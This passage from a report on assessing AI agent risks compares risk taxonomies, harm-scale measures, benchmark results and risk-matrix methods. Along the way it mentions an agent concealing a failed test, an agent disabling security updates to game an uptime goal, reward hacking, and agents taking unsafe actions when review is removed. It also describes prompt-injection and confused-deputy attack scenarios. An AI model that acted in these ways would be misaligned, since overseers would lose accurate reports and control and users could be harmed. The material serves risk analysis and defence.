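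An agent-originated risk may come from how two tasks interact, even when each is harmless by itself. In one example, an agent sets up a computer to calculate lighting for a video game, using a particular version of the graphics driver. Later it plans to install a newer driver to train an AI model on the same computer. The update would stop the lighting software from working, but checking the second task alone would not reveal the problem.

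Xiong and colleagues trained a monitor to predict such outcomes, and its results show that a chain can become recognisable only late. On a benchmark of risks in long plans, the monitor missed unsafe outcomes in 49.8% of cases when given only the first quarter of the trajectory, and in 7.5% when given the whole trajectory.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, use a different division. Their database, which they have since enlarged to 1,725 risks from 74 documents, includes a causal taxonomy with three questions:

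- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- Intent: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: did the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" category for cases that are mixed or unclear. The two schemes separate different cases, as these illustrative placements show:

| Example | *JANUS* | *The AI Risk Repository* |
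|---|---|---|
| A user tells an agent to send scam emails. | User | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Hidden text in an email makes an agent delete a folder. | Environment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| An agent misreads "clear it". | Agent | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| An agent knowingly conceals a failed test to get its work approved. | Agent, but with no matching category | AI, intentional, after deployment |
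| A developer carelessly trains a model on private records. | No category | Human, unintentional, before deployment |

In the first two rows, *JANUS* makes the more useful distinction for choosing an agent's safeguards. Checking users' requests will not stop a stranger's email, but the causal taxonomy puts both cases in the same cell. The causal taxonomy does better in the last two rows. The agent-originated categories in *JANUS* all describe mistakes or poor judgement, so none covers deliberate concealment. Its environment categories all describe attacks, so a tool that returns an outdated price with no attacker involved has no obvious place in them, though *AgentDoG* has a category for it.

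*JANUS* also has the same fault as flat lists, but within a category. Under "environment", it lists prompt injection, a method, beside data exfiltration, an aim that an attacker may use prompt injection to achieve.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from interaction between people and AI, which a choice between "human" and "AI" obscures. They coded the entity causing the risk as AI for 42% of risks, human for 38% and "other" for 21%. These percentages are shares of entries in published frameworks, so they reflect what researchers have written about, not how often each cause leads to harm. The timing categories have a similar weakness to the entity categories, because developers now update systems continuously after release. The researchers have not yet tested whether outsiders would assign the same categories, and their database does not record likelihood, severity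 or how risks affect one another.

### Documented mechanisms

Hoffmann began with real incidents. After reviewing more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann identified six recurring patterns in the events between deployment and harm, and calls these patterns mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Meaning | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system to do harm. | Apps that create fake nude pictures of real people |
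| Misuse | Users turn a system to harmful ends against its developer's intentions. | Forum users make celebrities' cloned voices say hateful things. |
| Attack | Somebody exploits a weakness in the system. | Users get past ChatGPT's safeguards with crafted prompts. |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or gives biased results. | Software in Arkansas wrongly cuts disabled people's hours of home care. |
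| Failure of human oversight | The person in charge does not catch or overrule a bad output. | British authorities cancel visas after a faulty check for cheating. |
| Integration harm | A working system harms people because of where or how somebody deploys it. | Starbucks's scheduling software gives staff unpredictable hours. |

Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and found that AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. Few of the incidents involve agents, but the list of mechanisms is still a useful check on schemes designed for agents, particularly because it includes integration harm.

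The Starbucks software predicted how busy each store would be and allocated shifts accordingly. It seems to have worked as intended, but workers received their schedules at short notice and their weekly hours varied widely, which made their incomes unstable. *AgentDoG* would have no failure mode that naturally fits this case, since the software did not malfunction and nobody attacked or misused it. The harm came from the choice of goal, which covered the company's costs but not the workers' need for a steady income. A team that lists only the ways its agent might malfunction will miss such harm, so it also has to ask what would happen to other people if the agent did exactly what the company wanted.

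### Where a chain should stop

Every cause has earlier causes. Before the malicious email reached the photographer's studio, the photographer had given the agent permission to delete files, and a developer had perhaps made that permission the default. Annotators for *ATBench* label the earliest factor that introduced the unsafe condition as the source. This rule is workable because they consider only the recorded trajectory, which may not include a permission granted months earlier.

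A risk statement should trace the causes of a harm back at least to one that a reader of the register can change. The photographer cannot stop strangers from writing but can withdraw the agent's permission to delete, so the statement should mention that permission. The developer's register might go back further, to how the developer trained the model to treat text from outsiders.

It is just as easy to end the chain too early. In 2016 the Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. According to Hoffmann, an evaluation in 2024 found that the system had led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest. A chain that ended with the extra dispatches would show only the burden on the police and leave out the people who waited longer for help.

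A team should therefore follow the chain until it reaches somebody who loses something, and then ask whether that loss causes a different loss to anybody else. It can stop when it no longer knows what evidence would confirm the next link. The delay to emergency calls belongs in the chain because researchers could measure response times. A claim that slower responses drove families out of the city would need its own evidence.

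### Several causes at once

The British visa case shows why one label per dimension can be too few. A testing company used voice recognition to detect candidates who had sent someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but reviewers agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Both the software and the reviewers failed, and better work by either could have prevented much of the harm.

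When a harm requires two failures, one risk statement should name both. When either failure would be enough, as with the two ways of losing the Harpers' pictures, each needs its own statement. The difference has a large effect on likelihood. If two independent failures each have a probability of 0.1, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 when both are required and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 when either is enough.

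However, failures are often not independent. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers probably trusted the software's result too much and used it as the starting point for their own judgement. If so, an error by the software made an error by the reviewers more likely, and multiplying the two probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of both errors. The same problem arises whenever a person must approve an agent's actions after reading the agent's own explanation.

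Li, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a single label may miss valid alternatives when there are several causes. This problem can be as serious when labelling harms. In one case in *AgentDoG*, a user asks an agent to congratulate the most active member of a company's internal group. A prompt injection diverts the agent, which sends screenshots to an unverified WhatsApp number and then congratulates the wrong person. The official harm label is "Functional & Opportunity Harm", which fits the misdirected congratulations but omits the possible loss of privacy from the screenshots.

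### Why incident reports seldom establish the cause

Most incident reports come from people outside the company involved, who can see the harm but not the system. In 48 of the 200 incidents in the random sample, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one for a harmful purpose. Intent is also hard to judge from outside, because many cases fall between accidental and deliberate, such as when a developer recklessly ignores an obvious danger. Hoffmann treated these cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. That rule is reasonable, but some cases may be counted as unintentional only because information was missing.

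When the cause of a harm is fairly clear, the evidence usually came from a source other than ordinary news reports. In Arkansas, people complained for a long time that software had cut their hours of care although their health had not changed. It took a lawsuit to force an inspection, which revealed mistakes in how the software handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The errors affected more than 19% of people in the care programme.

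COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows that a failure can be well documented while a later step towards harm remains uncertain. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. This established bias in the scores, but not what sentence any particular defendant would have received without a score. In one case the judge admitted that the score had encouraged a harsher sentence, but such direct evidence is unusual because few people who rely on an AI system's output will ever say so in public.

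For agents, developers' logs could make the early links easier to establish. *AgentDoG* describes a method for finding which step in a log led to a harmful action. It gives a model the steps one at a time and measures how much each new step raises the probability the model assigns to that action:

Δᵢ = log P(action | steps 1 to i) − log P(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

A large Δᵢ marks step i as influential. The method then examines each sentence in the most influential steps by removing it and by presenting it alone. For the recruitment agent, the line that the applicant had planted in the résumé received the highest scores.

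*AgentDoG* demonstrates this on only three cases and gives no overall accuracy. It also uses its own model to calculate the probabilities, so the scores show what would have influenced that model, which may differ from what influenced the agent. And a log of the agent's steps covers only what the agent did and saw through its tools. The log might show why the agent deleted the Harpers' pictures, but someone would still have to ask the photographer whether another copy existed.

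## How large the harm is

The third part of a risk statement is the scale of the harm. An agent that miscalculates a million bills is a higher-priority risk than one that miscalculates a single bill, even if both fail in the same way and harm the same kind of customer. Scale has several components, and combining them into one number too early can hide the most important one.

### The components of scale

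Suppose a university's agent deletes a student's notes from one lecture while clearing out old storage, and IT staff restore them within an hour. The student loses almost nothing. Each row below changes one fact and keeps the others the same:

| What changes | New version |
|---|---|
| Breadth | The agent deletes the notes of 3,000 students. |
| Intensity | It deletes the student's nearly finished thesis. |
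| Duration | IT staff take three weeks to restore the notes. |
| Reversibility | There is no backup, and nobody can restore the notes. |
| Susceptibility of the target | The student is in the middle of an open-book exam and has no other notes. |
| Dependence of other systems | Software turns these notes into audio for twelve blind students, who now have nothing to listen to. |

Susceptibility and dependence explain why a harm is large, but they are not extra components of it. A susceptible person suffers more from the same action, which raises the intensity. Dependence spreads the harm to more people, which raises the breadth. A team that added up the scores for all six rows would therefore count the blind students twice.

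How long a harm lasts is easy to confuse with whether it can be reversed. A broken leg may take months to heal, but it usually does. If an agent books the wrong flight and its user misses a funeral, the funeral is over in an hour, but the user can never attend it. The distinction can have legal consequences. The EU AI Act, as quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident if it is "serious and irreversible". Under that wording, a week-long power cut that engineers fully repaired might not qualify, unless it also harmed people's health, their property or the environment.

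### How agents respond when the stakes change

A careful employee would hesitate longer over 3,000 students' files than over one. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested in *AURA-Eval* whether agents do the same. They started from 157 records of agents at work, all involving risks that arose without an attacker. They cut each record off where the risk first appeared and, in 54 cases, made a second version that stopped just before the agent acted on it. A language model then rewrote the user's messages or the tools' outputs to change one fact, leaving the agent's earlier steps unchanged. Three models reviewed each rewrite. The model under test read the shortened record and produced the next thought and action.

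The changes covered six "risk mechanisms": harm intensity, scale, target susceptibility, system dependency, oversight and reversibility. (Other changes made the risk harder to spot.) Shang and colleagues use "scale" for the number of people, files or services that an action directly affects, which is only part of breadth. The blind students in the example would come under system dependency. Oversight means whether anything can stop the action before it takes effect, so it changes the likelihood of harm, not its size. None of the six mechanisms covers duration.

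The researchers also wrote many scenarios in two versions. In one, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and all work is saved. The agent can safely do as the user asks, so the scenario has a "safe path". In the other version, a video editor is open with unsaved work. Shutting down would now cause the harm, so the agent has to warn the user, ask, refuse or suggest something else. The final benchmark has 1,249 items, 625 with a safe path and 624 without. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of unsafe actions within each group of models:

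| Models | With a safe path | Without a safe path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 frontier models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| 10 other open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |
| 5 open-weight models with extra safety training | 13.0–17.9% | 36.1–77.1% |

All 20 models did worse on tasks they had no safe way to complete. A company that tests its agent only on tasks it can complete safely will therefore learn little about how the agent behaves when it should stop.

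In scenarios without a safe path, the average unsafe rate was 60% when the researchers changed oversight, 57% when they changed scale, and 38% when they changed harm intensity. Agents may notice what they are about to damage more readily than how many people the damage will affect. In one example, an agent clicked through a warning about unsaved video work, but waited when the open program was moving a database. The averages come from different sets of scenarios, so they do not isolate the effect of each mechanism.

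Comparing the same scenario before and after a change is more informative. Across nine models, the researchers removed review before execution in 86 cases where the model had originally acted safely, and the model then acted unsafely in 45 of them (52.3%). When they increased the scale instead, the model became unsafe in 14 of 78 cases (17.9%). Some models would probably have changed their answer if the researchers had just rerun the original scenario, but the lower figure for scale suggests that this explains only a minority of the 45 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became unsafe in 2 of 10 cases and Qwen3 32B in 8 of 9, though these numbers are too small to rank the models reliably.

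It is less clear that the missing review caused the change. In one scenario, a user wants to share a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers with a marketing agency. Eight of the nine models withheld the file at first. In the version without oversight, the user approves the sharing in advance, calls the data "standard marketing contact info" and becomes unavailable. All nine models then shared the file, and most repeated the user's description of it. They may have been responding to the permission or the reassuring label instead of the missing review.

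A company that removes an approval step usually also tells the agent to go ahead without it. Removing the step takes away a check on the agent and may make it less careful, so an error rate measured with the step in place is a poor guide to the error rate without it.

Language models also labeled which actions were unsafe. In a test on 84 actions, the majority label from five models matched the human label 78.6% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. The majority label matched the human one 97.4% of the time when all five models gave the same label and 63.0% when they split. Guessing between two labels would match about 50% of the time. The main results use a panel of three models, which was slightly less accurate than the panel of five in a wider check.

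With errors this common, the difference between 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33.0% for GPT-5.4 is not meaningful. The gap between scenarios with and without a safe path is much larger and appears in every model. Judges could have exaggerated it if they tended to answer "unsafe" whenever they read that a scenario had no safe path, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 52.3% figure is less reliable because it is based on so few verdicts. Favouritism does not seem to be a serious problem, since replacing any judge from the same company as the model under test changed the share of safe verdicts by at most 2.0 percentage points.

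### The MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity scale

For harm that has already occurred, the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates each entry in the AI Incident Database on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories. Ten of these derive from the harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They cover injuries and deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, property or the environment, toxic content, discrimination, loss of privacy, and harm to people's rights or to democratic norms (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

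MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* gives thresholds for the ten original categories, as used in a survey of experts. The tracker's own wording may differ slightly. Three of the categories show how the levels work:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
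| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Thresholds like these make ratings more consistent, but they combine how many people are harmed with how badly each person is harmed. If an agent loses a pensioner's entire savings of $9,000, the financial loss is rated negligible. A leak of 900 people's HIV status is rated a minor breach of privacy, while a leak of two million email addresses is rated severe. A team that uses the scale in a risk register should therefore also record how many people a harm affects and what each of them loses.

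Mylius warns that the levels are not equivalent across categories, so a severe financial loss may not be as bad as severe physical harm. But experts in the survey were told to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm, which makes sense only if the levels are roughly comparable.

A language model assigns the tracker's ratings. In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. The tracker now reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

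The MIT AI Incident Tracker states that it does not capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses, and better ratings would not fix this. An earlier page of the tracker, *Harm Severity*, reported that only one incident had caused more than negligible direct environmental damage. That is weak evidence that AI does little damage to the environment, because a data centre's electricity use is not an incident. Agents can also cause harm that is negligible in each case but substantial in total. For example, a billing agent that overcharges three million customers by $2 each costs them $6 million altogether.

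The number of incidents is not a reliable measure of scale either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two entries from 2024 described one case each, while the twelve from 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations, because some covered large numbers of users. The numbers of entries and conversations also depend on how many people used chatbots and how much journalists reported, so neither shows whether chatbots became more dangerous.

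Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) separately from harm. If harm grows faster than exposure, each use has become more dangerous on average. If exposure grows faster, total harm may rise even as the system gets safer. A company can apply the same test to its own agent by counting both its tasks and its errors.

### The expected-harm formula

A harm that has not happened yet also has a probability. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would lose and by the amount outstanding. The version for an agent is:

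Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity corresponds roughly to intensity, and blast radius to breadth. Suppose an electricity company's agent has a 2% chance each year of a fault that overcharges 50,000 customers by $30 each. The expected harm is 0.02 × $30 × 50,000 = $30,000 a year. The company can compare this figure with the cost of a safeguard. A $5,000 check that halved the probability would prevent an average of $15,000 in overcharges a year.

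Multiplying average severity by average breadth can underestimate harm when the two rise together. Suppose half of all faults cost 10 customers $10 each, and the other half cost 1,000 customers $1,000 each. Averaged across faults, the number of customers affected is 505 and the loss per customer is $505, which gives $255,025 per fault. The true average is ($100 + $1,000,000) ÷ 2 = $500,050, almost twice as much. It is safer to calculate the total loss for each kind of fault and then average the totals.

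The expected-value formula also requires a common unit, such as money, and people may reasonably refuse to put a price on a death or a loss of privacy. It also doesn't distinguish losses the company can refund from permanent ones. An assessment should therefore report the expected value together with any harms left unpriced, whether each loss can be reversed, and the worst case.

### A thousand agents with one flaw

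The worst case depends heavily on whether agents fail independently. Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 agents, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of an error that costs $10,000. Errors are independent in the first fleet, while the agents in the second are copies of one system, with a 1% chance per year that a shared flaw makes them all fail together.

| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
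|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a year without any loss | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Loss in a one-in-a-thousand year | About $210,000 | $10 million |

The independent fleet makes about ten errors in a typical year, and the company can budget for them. The copies will probably run for years without a loss, and a team that judged the two fleets by past incidents during that time would favour the copies, even though they are more dangerous.

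Real agents usually fall between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much the average behaviour of N agents varies. Here σ² is the variance of one agent's behaviour, after removing its appropriate response to the situation, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents:

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

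Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves ρσ² unchanged. If the correlation ρ is 0, a large fleet's errors almost cancel out, but if ρ is 1, the average error of a thousand agents varies as much as a single agent's error. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the average error of a thousand agents varies about as much as that of ten independent ones.

To estimate the correlation for real models, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. The more capable the models in a pair were, the more closely their remaining behaviour agreed. Whether they came from the same provider made no significant difference. If that result holds elsewhere, buying agents from two companies may give less protection than it appears to. The evidence is not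 strong, because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

Correlation is not always harmful. In a simulated market, adding more AI traders brought prices closer to the true value when the traders had accurate information. But when every trader in an all-AI market read the same false commentary, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline.

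Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for the worst losses. They use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and show that it has a floor, however large the fleet grows, when agents share a model. In their analysis, monitoring the agents cannot remove this floor. A company can lower it only in advance, by limiting how far its agents depend on any single model.

Shared flaws also weaken the common safeguard of having one agent check another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on the same model can fail on the same inputs, so the checker may approve the mistakes it was meant to catch. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists dependence on a few model providers as a source of accumulated risk for insurers, and notes that even withdrawing a widely used model could change the risks of many businesses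 at once.

A company that runs many copies of an agent needs separate risk statements for isolated errors and for a flaw that affects every copy, because a single entry with average values would describe neither. The statement for isolated errors should give a small breadth and a fairly high likelihood. The statement for the shared flaw should give a breadth that includes everyone the copies serve.

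### Composite scores

Many organisations combine such facts into a score so that they can rank their systems. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for agents in banks, which they call the Degree of Autonomy score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of a wrong or manipulated output, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. The weights range from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1 and face the strictest tests, those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

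The limit on T keeps an agent from scoring high just because it has many tools. One agent in the paper's simulated inventory has 60 tools but can only read data. If the score added up all the tools, it would be 32, near the top of the list. With the limit, it is 9.2, which puts the agent in Tier 3.

Multiplying impact by autonomy is harder to defend. Consider an agent that can place trades directly, without confirmation, which is the paper's benchmark for an impact of 10. Its autonomy is 2 because each trade goes ahead after a timeout unless a person steps in. Its only tool makes irreversible trades, so T is 5. Its score is 0.6 × (10 × 2) + 0.4 × 5 = 14, which puts it in Tier 3 with the agent that feeds a status dashboard. The validation rules therefore require only checks on its distribution of outputs, not the prompt-injection tests that Tier 1 agents must pass.

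Human intervention might justify a lower score if someone really were watching every trade. But it makes a bad trade less likely without reducing the possible loss, and multiplying likelihood by loss can hide a high value for one behind a low value for the other. The score also counts the lack of human confirmation twice, because that lack is part of the definition of an impact of 10 and also raises A.

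A deeper problem is that impact and autonomy are ordinal ratings, so only their order is certain. An impact of 8 is worse than an impact of 5, but nothing in the definitions makes it 1.6 times as bad. An agent with an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 3 has a product of 24, which ranks it slightly below an agent rated 5 on both, whose product is 25. If each step in impact meant a doubling of the loss, the first agent could do eight times as much damage as the second, and the ranking would reverse. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which ranking is right.

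### The dispute over risk matrices

A risk matrix has the same weakness. It is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and the cell in which a risk falls determines its priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and may give a smaller risk the higher rating. For example, suppose a matrix counts a likelihood above 10% as high and a loss above $1 million as high:

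| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing fault | 9%, low | $990,000, low | Green | $89,100 |
| Misdirected emails | 11%, high | $10,000, low | Amber | $1,100 |

The billing fault has 81 times the expected loss but the lower rating. Cox found that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. That pattern is likely for many agents, which often make small mistakes but rarely make disastrous ones.

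Multiplying the ratings doesn't remove the problem. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on IT security, gives an example where scenarios with the same product can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. Probabilistic risk assessment is one such method.

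Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a quick way to get results from a workshop and present them clearly, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Talbot also objects that Cox's paper relies on a poor example of how to define consequences. Clear definitions would reduce disagreement about which cell a risk belongs in, but they would not have helped with the billing fault, because its likelihood and loss were both known exactly.

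Risk matrices are easier to justify when nobody has good numbers, as with an agent that was just deployed. A precise probability would be little more than a guess, while engineers who discuss which cell a risk belongs in may at least discover that they have different failures in mind.

A team can keep that advantage and avoid much of the error by making each level ten times the one below it, for both likelihood and loss, and adding the levels instead of multiplying them. This works because the levels are then logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. The expected losses of two risks with the same total can still differ by a factor of up to 100. But if the totals differ by two or more, the risk with the higher total has the higher expected loss, provided the team has assigned the levels correctly.

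## Risks that agents add to those of other AI systems

Many organisations already keep a list of risks for a chatbot. When they turn the chatbot into an agent by giving it tools, some entries need no change, others need a higher rating for likelihood or scale, and a few risks are missing from the list.

### A test for agent-specific risk

One way to tell whether agents add a risk is to ask whether it would still exist if the model's output only went to a person to read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for people to use or act on, from agents, which can plan and act without a person stepping in.

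Suppose a property company manages 2,000 rented flats. Until now its model has only drafted text for staff. The company then lets the model email tenants, book repairs, pay contractors and change advertised rents (the company is invented):

| Risk | If a person only read the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model tells an employee the wrong notice period for a tenancy. | The employee would still receive the wrong answer. | Unchanged |
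| An applicant uses the model to write a fake reference. | The applicant would still get the letter. | Unchanged |
| A reply to one tenant contains another tenant's bank details. | An employee might notice before sending it. | Enlarged |
| Hidden text in an invoice manipulates the model. | It could mislead the reader but could not trigger a payment. | Enlarged |
| The agent pays a plumber twice. | No money would move. | New |
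| The agent floods a repair firm's booking site with requests. | The site would receive no requests. | New |

In this section, a risk is new if a model that only writes text does not pose it. Ordinary accounting software can also pay a plumber twice, so the finance department may have had that risk on its list for years. But an agent could also make a payment because of a sentence in an email, which accounting software would not do.

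The test works only if the person reads the model's output with some care. If a clerk copies every suggested rent onto the website without thinking, the model already sets the rents, and giving it a tool to change them adds little except speed.

The test also misses some effects of agency. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

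- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

The test of sending all output to a reader removes only the directness of the system's impact. Chan and colleagues point out that recommendation systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have an incentive to change what their users want or believe. Those users only look at a screen, so a team using this test would class the risk as unchanged, even though it comes from the system's pursuit of a goal. The team should therefore also consider whether the risk would exist if the model handled each request separately, with no aim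 carried over between them.

### Singapore's five types of outcome

IMDA lists five kinds of bad outcome from a single agent:

- Erroneous actions are plain mistakes, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code.
- Unauthorised actions go beyond what the agent may do, for example when company policy required it to ask a person first.
- Biased or unfair actions treat groups differently without good reason, as when an agent selects suppliers, distributes grants or screens job applicants.
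- Data breaches expose or alter sensitive data. A chatbot can leak data too, but an agent usually has access to more and may also be able to change it.
- Disruption to connected systems includes deleting the code of a live product or overwhelming another organisation's server.

By this test, bias and data breaches are mostly existing risks that agents enlarge, while disruption is mostly new. Erroneous actions could be either. A receptionist could correct a wrong appointment date in a draft letter before it was sent, but nobody has that chance if the agent has already booked the slot.

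The five types overlap. If the property company's agent rejects applicants with foreign names against company policy, its action is both biased and unauthorised. The types also do not specify what harm results. IMDA notes that the consequence of an error depends on the action, and that a wrong date for a medical appointment, for example, may affect a patient's health. The list therefore works best as a set of prompts for writing risk statements.

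### Excessive privileges

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency that co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, announced it on 1 May. Much of the guidance concerns agents with more access than their work requires. In one hypothetical scenario, an organisation has an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers:

1. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, at launch.
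2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent and so gains the use of the agent's privileges.
4. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which somebody with few permissions gets a trusted program to do what they could not do themselves. The organisation might have rated the tool as low-risk because the tool itself could do little, but the possible damage depended on everything the agent could do.

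An agent can become a confused deputy even if none of its tools is compromised. In another scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the IT group that is allowed to delete logs, but the agent can write to the whole file system and deletes them. If a model had only drafted instructions for an administrator, the administrator could have asked why the logs should be deleted.

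### Satisfying a goal in unintended ways

Some agents cause harm by doing very well at the task as defined. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much of the time as possible. Security updates require restarts, which count as time offline, so the agent can improve its result by switching off the updates. Managers then see higher uptime while known security holes accumulate.

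Specification gaming occurs when an AI system meets its stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. It is called reward hacking when the system exploits the signal used to train it. Chan and colleagues describe a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which left the course and circled indefinitely because that earned more points than finishing the race. They also cite research in which larger models or longer training led to sudden increases in reward hacking. More capable systems are better at finding loopholes, so a company can't expect a model upgrade to solve the problem.

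Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs. Nothing malfunctions in the uptime example or in Starbucks's scheduling software, and the fault in both lies in the goal. If the model had only recommended switching off the updates, most administrators would have refused.

### Speed and cascading error

Speed increases the scale of almost any harm an agent can cause. IMDA warns that agents may act too fast for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does damage. Suppose the property company's agent sends a different tenant a rent demand with the wrong amount every two seconds. If somebody stops it after 20 minutes, 600 tenants will have received one. An employee who spent two minutes on each letter would have sent ten in that time, with a chance to spot the error in each.

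Requiring approval for each letter would slow the agent down, but the approver would face hundreds of nearly identical requests. IMDA notes that such constant oversight leads to alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

In a cascade, a mistake at one step becomes the basis for later ones. The Gradient Institute, which wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer:

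1. A forecasting agent correctly analyses complex market trends but misreads a bar chart, taking "10.5K units" for "105K units".
2. A purchasing agent trusts the forecast and orders materials for 105,000 units, paying extra for fast delivery.
3. A planning agent sees the forecast and the incoming materials, moves workers from other products and books overtime.
4. A logistics agent hires a fleet of trucks and reserves warehouse space in three states.

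The forecast is wrong by a factor of ten throughout, but the money committed because of it grows to millions before managers notice. The incoming materials also seem to confirm the forecast to the planning agent, but the purchasing agent ordered them because of the same misreading.

The Gradient Institute attributes cascading errors between agents partly to the uneven abilities of language models, which may do well at a difficult task and fail at an easier, related one. For example, an agent might produce an excellent trend analysis but misread a simple chart, a mistake that a person who had seen the analysis would not expect. Another agent that receives the resulting forecast will typically accept it without the sanity check a human colleague might make.

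Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make an error that leads to further errors. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of an error, about 40% of tasks will contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Many of these errors will be harmless, and the agent may correct some itself, but a test of single steps would make the agent seem much more reliable than it is over a whole task.

### Miscoordination

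According to the Gradient Institute, interaction between agents can make existing failures more or less common, and can also produce failures that no single agent could have. The institute lists six failure modes, of which only cascading failures also arise in a set-up equivalent to a single agent. The other five are communication failures, monoculture (agents built on similar models fail in similar ways), conformity bias, poor anticipation of other agents, and mixed motives.

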